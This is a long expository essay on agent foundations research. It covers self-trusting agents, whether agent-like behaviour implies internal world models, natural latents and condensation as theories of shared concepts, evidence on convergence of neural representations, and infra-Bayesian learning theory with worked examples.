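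Most of the difficulty is in the second inequality. The agent must either overestimate the value of its later choice or estimate it as accurately as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it almost defeats the purpose. They also allow each self-modification to change only one later response. The agent has to form expectations about its own expectations, and they leave open how it could do this with limited computing power. They describe their proofs as sketches and say that such theorems are a long way from giving practical advice.

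The theorem also applies regardless of an agent's goal, so an agent with a harmful goal that met the assumptions would have just as little reason to change itself. Tiling could help preserve an AI system's good properties, but developers would first have to build them in.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Communication & Trust*, which Demski wrote for a 2025 conference, drops the separate class of self-modifying actions whose effects are certain and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. He calls it an incremental improvement. *Tiling Without Omniscience* replaces the perfect estimate of the later choice with one whose error averages out to zero as the agent learns.

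Demski has moved further from decision theory. *Abram Demski*, a profile from MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers, describes his current model. The model has two logical inductors, the market-like reasoners that Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress in AI, and Demski wants to know when the first should trust the second. This is much closer to the practical problem than an agent that trusts a copy of itself, because people and AI systems reason differently. It is also harder, because the 2025 proof relies on both selves using the same decision rule.

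### Does agent-like behaviour imply an agent inside?

All of these theorems are about agents that explicitly calculate expected utility. Developers train modern AI systems by adjusting parameters until the system performs well, but performance alone does not show that a system contains beliefs, goals and a procedure for choosing between plans. Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. This question, now called the agent structure problem, is a central interest of Dovetail, a small research group led by former MIRI fellow Alex Altair.

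A giant lookup table that lists the right action for every possible history could behave exactly like a good planner without planning anything. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, therefore looks for conditions that would rule out such policies, and one natural condition is a limit on size. If there are ten possible observations at each step, a table that covers every history of twenty steps needs $10^{20}$ entries for the last step alone, whereas a program that models the environment and searches for good actions can be short. The conjecture is that a policy that is short enough and performs well enough in a wide enough range of environments must be close to an agent in structure. Altair tries to state this precisely but does not prove it. Even defining "agent structure" in a way that covers neural networks is difficult.

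The best-known theorem on part of this question came from outside the MIRI tradition. *General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent sees the current state completely and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is made up of simpler goals, such as reaching one state and then another, and its depth is the number of these parts. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

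Let $p$ be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate $\hat p$ from the agent's choices alone, with

$$|\hat p - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $p$ is 0.3 and the agent is perfect at goals up to depth 101, the error is at most about 0.065. At depth 10,001 it is at most 0.0065.

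The method offers the agent a choice of two bets. It can aim for the transition to happen at most $k$ times in 100 attempts, or more than $k$ times, and its first action shows which it has chosen. A competent agent bets on more than $k$ when $k$ is small and switches to at most $k$ when $k$ is large. If it switches near $k = 30$, the transition probability must be about 0.3. The argument requires long goals. The paper also proves that an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes need not reveal anything useful about these probabilities, since it can know which action is best without knowing how likely that action is to work.

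This is a strong result, but it does not solve the agent structure problem. "Contain" here means that someone can work out the transition probabilities by questioning the agent about enough goals. The theorem does not show that a network stores them in any recognisable place or uses them to plan. It applies even to a giant lookup table, if the table's answers are good enough for every goal. It also does not show what a system wants, because the experimenter supplies the goals.

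The theorem also does not show that any particular trained system meets its conditions. Language-model agents see only part of their environment, which keeps changing, and nobody can test them on every goal up to a large depth. Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate probabilities from agents trained in a small simulated environment, even though those agents did not meet the success condition for every goal. This suggests that the method can work when the theorem's conditions are not fully met, but the agents tested were much simpler than a frontier model.

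### What the institution was worth

MIRI had given the theorists salaries and colleagues, and losing these clearly set back their work. Demski lost months of research time, and work on tiling came close to depending on one person. But he quickly found new collaborators. Two of his four mentees at AI Safety Camp in spring 2025, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, co-wrote *Understanding Trust* with him. Work on tiling agents continued on a tiny scale, and the Shallow Review of alignment research for 2025 lists four papers on it.

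Independence also let Demski work in public. He wrote that highly secretive research at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out, that it was hard to see how such work could do any good, and that a lack of outside feedback probably slowed it down. After leaving, he opened research calls to other people and recorded most meetings of his 2025 project, though he found the recordings so hard to edit that he didn't start publishing them until January 2026. This openness was a real gain, but it came from escaping MIRI's habits, and a different institution could have offered him the same openness along with a salary.

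Resolution may turn out to be that institution. Its default is to publish openly, and it plans to give its research directors considerable freedom. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced that he, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni would continue research in the spirit of the MIRI team. Their first projects are on concepts (building on Eisenstat's theory of condensation), trust and legitimacy, and better foundations for game theory. They plan to recruit more experienced researchers soon and junior ones later.

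Gillen's team joined Resolution partly to find out whether AI can speed up its work. Resolution is investing heavily in automated research, and Gillen worried that this might also help make AI more capable and so leave less time for alignment. His best guess is that it will not, but the team does not want joining to count as an endorsement of everything else Resolution does. Gillen also thinks his team's research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he agrees with MIRI that delaying or stopping the race towards it is generally a higher priority.

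## Do different minds arrive at the same concepts?

Under some conditions, different minds must arrive at the same concepts. Two theories from 2025 describe when agents that model the same world can translate certain concepts into each other's terms. Nobody has shown that people and AI systems meet those conditions for the concepts that human goals depend on. Trained neural networks resemble one another internally, but less closely than the theorems require.

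The question matters for alignment because people state their goals in human concepts. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a request for a copy of a strawberry that matches the original cell for cell but not molecule for molecule. A machine can carry this out only if it has something that corresponds to "cell", or if someone can describe a cell in the terms it does use. Demski and Garrabrant raised a similar difficulty for a single agent whose ontology changes as it learns. The general problem, which the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous, is that two models can predict the same observations with completely different internal parts.

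According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth developed, the problem is much milder in practice. An abstraction is a summary of a system that leaves out most of the detail and keeps what is useful for prediction. The hypothesis combines one claim each about the world, learners and people.

The first claim is that good abstractions exist in the world. An engineer can ignore the electrons in a computer chip and track only voltages, then ignore the voltages and think about logic. A mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction but not the movement of each hair, because noise drowns out such small effects before they reach the mouse. The second claim is that many different kinds of mind settle on the same abstractions because they need to predict similar things. The third is that everyday human concepts are among these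 abstractions. Children learn a new word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have most of the concept before they hear the word.

Few people dispute that the world permits useful summaries. The claim about learners is much bolder, and it could hold for animals and today's networks but fail for a system that can track far more detail than people. If all three claims are true, people could find a human concept inside a machine and use it to state a goal, but they would still have to make the machine pursue that goal.

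### Natural latents

Models explain observations using latent variables, or latents, which are quantities that are not observed directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The agents agree on the probability of every combination of observations, but they may explain the observations with different latents, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. Each agent's latent must fully account for the connection between the two parts. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses.

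She has this guarantee exactly when her latent is a natural latent, which means that it meets two conditions. Mediation requires the two parts to be independent once the latent is known:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

Redundancy requires that either part alone is enough to work out the latent:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. Anyone can estimate it from one small region, and two well-separated regions have almost nothing else in common.

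The proof for the exact case is short. Once Bob's latent is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent. Alice can calculate her latent from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone, and the two answers always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so fixing Bob's latent also fixes Alice's. Her latent is therefore a function of his.

Redundancy is also necessary. Bob can use a copy of $X_1$ as his latent, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once $X_1$ is known. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could instead copy $X_2$, so her latent must also be a function of $X_2$.

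Real concepts meet these conditions only roughly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The mediation error $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share when Bob's latent is known. The redundancy error $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that can remain, on average, after seeing only one of the parts. With $H$ for uncertainty (entropy) and $I$ for shared information, the translation theorem becomes

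$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) \;\le\; I(\Lambda^A; X_1 \mid \Lambda^B) + \epsilon_{\text{red}} \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

The left inequality holds because $X_1$ nearly determines Alice's latent. The right one holds because $X_2$ nearly determines it too, so $X_1$ can carry only slightly more information about Alice's latent than about $X_2$. Small errors in the conditions therefore cause only small errors in translation.

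Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, where one lands heads with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8. Alice and Bob see two batches of ten flips of the chosen coin. Alice's latent is which coin was picked. The batches are independent given the coin, so mediation is exact. Someone who guesses the coin from the majority in one batch, and at random after a tie, is wrong about 2 per cent of the time. The average uncertainty about the coin falls from 1 bit before any flips to 0.065 bits after one batch.

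Bob may never think about coins. His latent could be the number of heads in the first batch, which also makes the batches independent. The theorem guarantees that any such latent leaves at most 0.13 bits of uncertainty about which coin it is, and this one leaves 0.065. So Bob can express Alice's concept in his own terms, even though he has no word for it.

If each batch is a single flip, the translation fails. The coin still mediates, but one flip identifies it wrongly 20 per cent of the time, so if Bob's latent is the result of the first flip, he cannot reliably recover Alice's concept. No other latent meets both conditions exactly. All four combinations of heads and tails are possible, so any quantity that comes out the same when calculated from either flip must be a constant, and a constant cannot explain why the flips agree 68 per cent of the time. By the approximate measure a constant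 is only about 0.1 bits short, because single flips share so little information, but it has no content to translate.

Wentworth and Lorell calculated a larger example, in which the coin's bias can be anything from 0 to 1 and each batch has 1,000 flips. The redundant quantity is whether most flips in a batch land heads. Seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, almost all of it from coins with a bias close to one half. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

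These results show that a natural latent is translatable, but not that any given mind will use one. Wentworth and Lorell give an intuitive reason to expect it. A natural latent contains the least information that still accounts for the connection between the two parts, so a system with limited capacity should tend to use it when predicting one part from the other. This argument is plausible, but it does not prove that learning systems behave this way.

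### Condensation

A natural latent is a single concept that every observation reveals, but most concepts concern only some of what an agent observes. Eisenstat's theory of condensation, from the same year, deals with whole systems of concepts. In *Condensation* (2025), Demski explains the theory by comparison to an information desk where clerks answer guests' questions from notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a guest asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the effort is measured by the total amount of text fetched.

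An ordinary compressed file is inefficient at this desk, because the clerk has to fetch all of it to answer any question. A separate notebook for each question is also wasteful, because the notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics would both have to explain differential equations, and a guest who asked about both would get the explanation twice. It is better to put differential equations in their own notebook and tag it for both subjects.

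*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a numerical example. A fair coin flip sets the topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then chosen from two on that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The topic is one bit of information and each word choice is another, so the first two words together contain three bits. An agent that stores each word whole has to read four bits to recover those two words, because each stored word includes the topic. If it stores the topic once, tagged as belonging to all three words, it reads only three bits.

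In the mathematical version, $Y_A$ is the latent that contributes to exactly the observations in the set $A$. To answer a question about a set $S$, the agent needs every latent whose set overlaps $S$. Latents with larger sets, written $Y_{\supsetneq A}$, can help to encode $Y_A$, so the cost is

$$\sum_{A \cap S \neq \varnothing} H(Y_A \mid Y_{\supsetneq A}) \;\ge\; H(X_S).$$

A condensation is perfect if the two sides are equal for every $S$. Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same observations correspond. For each set $A$, one agent's latent $Y_A$ and the latents above it, taken together, are a function of the other agent's latents in the same positions.

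A small change to Kirchner's example shows what condensation adds. If another coin decides whether the first two words are in capitals, there is no longer a natural latent for all three words. Any latent that makes them independent must include the capitalization, which the third word does not reveal. Condensation handles this case by storing the topic for all three words and the capitalization for the first two.

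The two theories also require different things of the agents. Wentworth and Lorell require only that Bob's latent account for the connection. Eisenstat requires both agents to organise their knowledge efficiently, and this stronger requirement yields agreement on many concepts at once. In *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) proved that agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's approach is too objective and wants to explain what agents have in common without assuming one correct way to describe the world. Demski points out that Eisenstat's mathematics does not yet reflect this preference, because it also picks out one correct set of latents, up to translation.

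Some data have no good condensation. One example is two fair coin flips and a third observation that records whether they matched. Any two of these observations are independent, so there is nothing to put in a shared notebook, and the agent has to store all three separately. Reading everything then takes three bits, although any two determine the third. Demski also notes that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, and that its rules about tags and simultaneous questions are hard to justify except by the results they make possible.

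*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes cases where only a weaker kind of agreement can be expected. One is a random walk, a value that goes up or down by one at each step. An agent can describe the walk by recording its value near the middle, then near the middle of each half, and so on. Another agent may divide the walk at different points. No single value in one description then matches a single value in the other, but a few values from one together give a fairly good estimate of a value in the other. If human and machine concepts are related in this way, a human word would correspond to a small group of machine concepts. That would still be useful, but a developer could not look for a single place in the network that represents "harm".

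### The 2023 critique and what has changed

In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's work. They separated its claims, wrote out proofs he had only sketched, and found that several important claims had no proof. The theorems applied to systems with infinitely many variables, whereas people form abstractions of finite ones. The theorems also described what information an abstraction contains but not how a mind represents it. The definitions depended on how someone divides the world into variables, and hardly anyone had done experiments.

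Wentworth agreed with much of this. He admitted that he had been overexcited about one claim and that finite systems had turned out harder than he expected. He defended his informal style, arguing that making definitions precise is a waste of time until someone has found the right ones.

The complaint about infinity does not apply to the 2025 theorem, which covers two finite observations and gives explicit error bounds. The choice of variables is still a problem, because Alice and Bob have to agree on $X_1$ and $X_2$ before the theorem applies. In the coin example, the coin's identity is a natural latent when the flips are grouped into two batches of ten. It is no longer one when the same flips are treated as twenty separate observations, because a single flip gives too little information about which coin it is.

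Wentworth replied in 2023 that physical space provides a strongly preferred way to divide things up, and that nobody would use a variable that mixes five distant places. One critic answered that physicists reasonably describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, and these variables mix all the particles. Other critics have since argued that even temperature depends on which differences an observer chooses to ignore. Physical space is also little help with concepts such as number. One reader pointed out that a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water are three things, but nobody can recover the "three" from the rug alone.

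Another reader thought the work needed more learning theory, since a claim about what all minds learn should explain how much data and computation the learning takes. Neither 2025 theory explains this. One of the three critics later wrote that people were discussing natural abstractions much less than before. Shallow Review estimates that one to ten full-time equivalents work on them.

### Do trained networks converge?

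The shortage of experiments was a serious complaint because the hypothesis is largely about what learners do. Chan, Lang and Jenner described the existing evidence as mixed. For example, different image networks often learn similar features, but separate training runs of the language model BERT generalise differently to new tasks. Most of the newer evidence comes from machine-learning researchers who compare representations, the lists of numbers networks use to encode their inputs.

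*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposed that networks with different designs and training data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks represented images more similarly to one another than weaker models did. It also compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, it took the picture's nearest neighbours in the vision model and the caption's nearest neighbours in the language model, and counted how many matched. Better language models matched vision models more closely.

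The highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1, meaning that the models shared about 1.6 of every ten neighbours. With ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs, chance alone would give a score of $10/1023$, or about 0.01, which is 0.1 neighbours in ten. The overlap is far too large to be coincidence, but most of the neighbours still differed. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a sign of major differences.

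*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* suggests that models converge because few representations work well for many tasks at once, and because large networks are better at finding these representations and tend towards simple ones. It also proves that certain learners reach the same measure of similarity in an idealised world where every kind of observation preserves all the information about events. Pictures and captions do not preserve everything, and more detailed captions did make the models' representations more similar.

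Large networks can also look similar because of how similarity is measured. Some similarity scores rise when representations contain more numbers, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which favours deep networks because they have more chances to match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both effects in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They repeatedly shuffled the captions so that these no longer matched their pictures, reran the whole comparison each time, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

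Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between a standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how far apart inputs are.

This conclusion is now also disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that applying the correction to the best match across layers can itself remove the trend in overall similarity. They consider convergence of the whole structure an open question. They also note that the Platonic hypothesis claims the strongest form of agreement but relies on evidence from one of the weakest. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure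 differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that representations converge "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what they converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) is more sceptical and warns that similarity scores may partly reflect accidental correlations. It recommends studying how a system uses its representations to perform tasks. Most comparisons so far involve networks that process fixed images or text. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), convergence is largely unexplored in models that predict the effects of actions.

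Even strong similarity between networks would not show that the theorems' conditions hold. A similarity score compares whole representations, whereas a natural latent is a particular variable that can be recovered from each of several observations and, once known, makes them independent of each other. Two networks can both place dogs near dogs and still draw the boundary of "dog" differently. The scores are also averages over ordinary inputs, so they reveal little about the unusual cases that a strong optimiser would exploit. All these networks also learned from data that people selected and, in the case of text, wrote. Their similarity may come from this shared source, so it is weak evidence about minds in general, but stronger evidence about AI systems that learn from human data.

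Some work comes closer to latent variables, including experiments on belief states inside transformers, the networks behind language models. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) proves a result about networks that learn to predict the next word. It assumes that hidden concepts $c$ generate the text and that the data are diverse enough. The network's representation of an input $x$ is then approximately

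$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c = c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b,$$

where $A$ is a matrix, $b$ is a constant vector, and the brackets list the log-probability of each possible value of the concepts. In other words, the network encodes how likely each concept is, up to a linear transformation. This explains how simple prediction could lead different networks to the same concepts. But the proof assumes that the concepts are there in the data, so it cannot show that they are the ones people use.

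Kirchner made the first attempt to calculate condensation scores for trained networks. The experiment compared two ways of extracting features from a network's internal activity. Sparse autoencoders extract many features, only a few of which are active at once, while principal component analysis finds the directions in which the activity varies most. On artificial data with seven hidden yes-or-no concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86 per cent of the way to the best possible score. It also did better than principal component analysis on the openings of children's stories. Principal component analysis did better on a task where the model GPT-2 had to recognise which of fifty words had come up again, because a few broad features describe a fifty-way choice better than a few features that each detect one word.

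The score therefore responds sensibly to the structure of the data, but Kirchner did not test the central claim of Eisenstat's theory, that two good condensations of real data agree. Kirchner suggested training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they find the same concepts about the same parts of the text.

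## Can learning theory say what an aligned agent is?

Learning theory cannot yet define an aligned agent, although it can now explain a good deal about what it means to act well in a world too complicated to model. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to build a theory of agents on statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with questions such as how much data a mind needs to learn a concept. The theories of natural latents and condensation do not answer that question.

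Kosoy wants to define agents, goals and alignment mathematically and prove that some learning algorithm satisfies the definition. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* calls this a "desiderata-first approach". The more common approach is to start with an algorithm that might lead to AGI and look for a way to make it safe. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy described an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it is part of, and uses them to make long-term plans. She wants the formal definition to cover people as well as machines, because she may need it to design an AI that learns what people value.

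### Regret

The main measure of success is regret, the gap between the reward a learner collects and the reward it could have collected if it had known its environment from the start. If the best action earns $r^*$ per round on average and the learner earns $r_n$ in round $n$, its regret after $N$ rounds is

$$N r^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n\Big].$$

The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit. In each round an agent pulls one of $K$ arms and receives a reward between −1 and 1, drawn from that arm's fixed distribution. A standard algorithm tracks the average reward of every arm, adds a bonus for arms it has rarely tried, and pulls the arm with the highest total. Its regret over $N$ rounds is at most $8\sqrt{KN\ln N} + 3K$. With two arms and a million rounds, this bound is about 42,000, or 0.042 per round. After 100 million rounds it is less than 0.005 per round.

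Kosoy wants guarantees like this for agents in general. A regret bound covers every environment in a stated class and gives the rate at which the learner improves, whereas a test shows only how a system behaved in the situations tested. Regret could also be used to define competence, since an agent can be said to pursue a goal well if it has low regret when the reward measures progress towards that goal. An aligned agent would then, roughly, be one with low regret relative to its user's goals. The agent would still have to find out what those goals are, and they may concern things it cannot observe.

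Ordinary regret bounds rely on assumptions that fail in the real world. For example, they usually assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. Suppose it must choose between two doors that lock behind it. One leads to a reward of 1 in each of the $N$ later rounds and the other to nothing, and the agent has no information about which is which. In at least one of the two possible worlds, its expected regret is at least $N/2$. More data cannot help because they arrive after the choice. Learning theorists call such situations traps and normally exclude them, for instance by assuming that the world resets after each episode. Kosoy instead proposes delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can hand some of its choices to an adviser who knows how to avoid traps.

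Ordinary bounds also assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy object in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) that any family of hypotheses containing an exact description of physical law would be intractably large, if only because the physical world performs far more computation than the agent can. Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy, who is smaller than the world she lives in, has the same problem. Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents with this problem.

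### Hypotheses that leave something open

A Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might observe, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some of these probabilities open. It does this with a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions, any of which might be correct.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of an algorithm that sets a city's traffic lights. The algorithm can learn how many leisure trips residents make on average, but it may never find a reliable pattern in whether they drive to the beach or the cinema, because that depends on the weather, the films and even the lights themselves. The credal set therefore contains every distribution with the correct average number of trips, however those trips divide between the two destinations.

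The agent values each action by its worst case in the set. If $\kappa$ is the credal set and $r(a)$ the reward from action $a$, the value is

$$V(a) = \min_{\mu \in \kappa} \mathbb{E}_\mu[r(a)],$$

and the agent takes the action with the highest value. The requirement that the set be convex costs nothing, because adding mixtures of distributions that are already in the set does not change the worst case.

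Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7, and an agent values each bet at its lowest possible average payoff. A bet that pays 1 on heads is then worth 0.4, and a bet that pays 1 on tails is worth 0.3, so the agent prefers a sure payment of 0.45 to either bet. No Bayesian would choose the sure payment, because a Bayesian gives heads a single probability $p$ and values the bets at $p$ and $1-p$, one of which is at least 0.5.

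An agent that can randomise does better still. If it tosses its own fair coin to choose a bet, it wins half the time on average, whatever the probability of heads. So part of the caution in this example comes from making the agent commit to a single bet. Kosoy notes that randomising never improves a Bayesian's expected reward but can improve the worst case over a credal set.

Many people reason in this cautious way. In the Ellsberg paradox experiment, they value a bet on an urn with an unknown mixture of red and black balls less than the same bet on an urn with fifty of each, even though they do not care which colour they bet on. A credal set explains these choices, but no single prior does. This makes the rule a plausible description of how people treat unknown probabilities, though it is weak evidence that an ideal agent should follow the rule.

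### From one bet to a sequence of decisions

An agent that acts more than once must revise its beliefs, and the obvious method leads it to abandon good plans. Suppose a light turns red or green with equal probability. The agent considers two possibilities and has no idea how likely each is. In the first, green gives a reward of 1, and a coin flipped after red always lands tails. In the second, green gives no reward, and the coin flipped after red always lands heads. If the light is red, the agent can either bet on heads for a reward of 1 or accept a guaranteed reward of 0.3.

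Before the light changes, a plan to take the bet is worth 0.5 in both cases. A plan to accept the sure payment is worth 0.65 in the first case but 0.15 in the second, so the agent should plan to bet. Once it sees red, the bet might pay nothing, while the sure payment is always 0.3. An agent that discards everything about green now switches to the sure payment.

The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping a record of the reward from the branch that did not happen. Each distribution $\mu$ in the set gets a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and the agent values a reward function $f$ at

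$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b.$$

After red, both cases have a scale of 0.5, the probability of red. The first case has an offset of 0.5, because green had a probability of 0.5 and would have paid 1, and the second has an offset of 0. The bet is again worth 0.5 in both cases and the sure payment is worth 0.15 at worst, so the agent sticks to its plan. Like the updateless agents in Demski's work, it does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. The resemblance comes from the theory's history. Kosoy told Petillo that she reached the theory through work on logical uncertainty, which people had taken up because of updateless decision theory.

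Learning adds one more layer, because the agent does not know which credal sets are right. Each hypothesis $M$ now assigns a credal set to every action. In every round, the outcome may come from any distribution in the set for the chosen action, and the choice of distribution may depend on everything that has happened so far, as if an opponent were making it. Let $v_M$ be the highest average reward that a single action can guarantee if $M$ is true. Appel and Kosoy define the regret against $M$ after $T$ rounds as

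$$\max_{\text{worlds that fit } M}\Big(T v_M - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]\Big).$$

This is a more modest target than in the ordinary definition, because $v_M$ is only a guaranteed minimum. In exchange, a hypothesis only has to be right about the parts of the world it describes. Realizability is still required, since at least one hypothesis must be true in this sense, but it is a much weaker assumption.

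The definition also limits how pessimistic a successful learner can be, because several hypotheses can be true at once. If the probability of heads is always between 0.6 and 0.7, it is also always between 0.4 and 0.7. Under the narrower hypothesis, betting on heads earns at least 0.6 on average. A learner with low regret against both hypotheses must therefore average about 0.6 or more, and the 0.45 is not enough.

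### What the group has proved since 2024

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, which was Kosoy's master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, contains a learner for such problems. The algorithm is pessimistic within each hypothesis but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. It picks the surviving hypothesis that guarantees the most reward and repeats the best action for it until the results are informative enough to rule out some of the remaining hypotheses. If the results fit the chosen hypothesis, the agent receives roughly the guaranteed reward even if the hypothesis is false. If they do not fit, the agent has learned something. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term that does not depend on $N$, its regret is at most proportional to

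$$\frac{R}{S}\, D_Z^2\, D_W^{5/6}\, \sqrt{N}.$$

Here $D_Z$ is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, $D_W$ is the number of linear conditions that each hypothesis places on the average outcome, and $R$ and $S$ describe the geometry of the problem. The number of possible actions does not appear, so it can be infinite.

The assumptions are restrictive. Each credal set must be defined by linear equations on the average outcome. The reward must depend on the outcome in a well-behaved way, and the family of hypotheses must have a simple linear structure. The traffic example qualifies because it fixes the average number of trips, but the coin example in its simplest form does not, because a probability between 0.4 and 0.7 is a pair of inequalities. Kosoy reports that if the agent observes only its reward, hypotheses that set a minimum or maximum on the expected reward often have poor regret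 bounds. Incomplete knowledge is therefore not always learnable, even in a bandit.

Appel and Kosoy removed most of these restrictions a year later. They allow any convex credal sets and ask which classes of hypotheses a learner can handle, meaning that its regret grows no faster than $T^p$ for some $p$ below 1. The answer depends mainly on a quantity that measures how well an agent can earn reward while finding out which hypotheses are true. No algorithm can succeed if this quantity shrinks too slowly as the agent's estimates improve, but theirs succeeds if the quantity shrinks fast enough and the agent can make good enough estimates.

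The estimates come from a prediction market, an idea that goes back partly to logical induction. Every hypothesis has a bettor who reliably makes money if that hypothesis is true and the market's predictions conflict with it. Another bettor reliably makes money if the market's predictions of reward are too high. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, which means no bettor can keep winning. The predictions therefore cannot conflict with a true hypothesis for long. For a finite list of $m$ hypotheses, the total prediction error is at most $\ln(2m/\delta)$ with probability $1-\delta$. With 1,000 hypotheses and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is about 12, regardless of the number of rounds.

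Appel and Kosoy also applied the theory to reinforcement learning in episodes, where the number of states is finite and actions have partly unpredictable effects. With $H$ steps per episode, $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes, regret grows no faster than $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew with $T^{2/3}$.

This is a clear mathematical advance, but the guarantee requires a very large number of episodes. In a tiny world with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, where an episode's total reward is on the order of 1, the bound guarantees an average regret below 0.1 only after 40 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 1,000 states it takes 40 trillion. The algorithm might do much better than its bound in practice, but it is also too slow to run on large problems, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one exists.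 Developers train neural networks on problems with far too many states to list, so the theorem does not apply to them. In the theorem's setting, each episode also starts afresh, which removes the traps.

In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) studies a problem with no probabilities, actions or goals. A learner sees an input and predicts a set of possible labels. For example, if it is learning the grammar of a programming language, the input is the text so far and the labels are the symbols that could come next. A prediction is correct if it includes the symbol that actually appears and nothing that the true grammar forbids. With finitely many labels, the best upper bound that a learner can guarantee on its mistakes over $N$ rounds either stays below a fixed limit, grows roughly as $\sqrt{N}$, or equals $N$. The $\sqrt{N}$ case does not exist in the standard theory, where every input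 has one right answer.

One of the paper's examples shows where the square root comes from. Exactly one of infinitely many inputs must always have the label 1, and every other input can have 0 or 1. The answer "either" is too vague for the special input, but "only 1" may be wrong for an ordinary one. A learner can answer "either" until an input has produced $m$ ones and no zeros, and then switch to "only 1" for that input. It makes up to $m$ mistakes on the special input and at most one on each ordinary input that reaches the switch, and over $N$ rounds at most $N/m$ ordinary inputs can do so. The total, $m + N/m$, is smallest when $m = \sqrt{N}$, so over 10,000 rounds the learner makes at most about 200 mistakes. Kosoy's theorem shows that no learner without randomness can guarantee fewer than 100.

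The paper assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses fits all the data. Kosoy reports that early attempts to drop this assumption suggest the classical methods do not work without it. So even in this very simple setting, the problem that motivated the agenda is only partly solved.

### A working infra-Bayesian agent

In 2026 a different group, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*). They worked in the SPAR research programme, mentored by Demski's collaborator Paul Rapoport. Their agent does not use a neural network. It stores its credal set as a short list of corner points and handles only problems in which nothing carries over from one round to the next, such as two-armed bandits.

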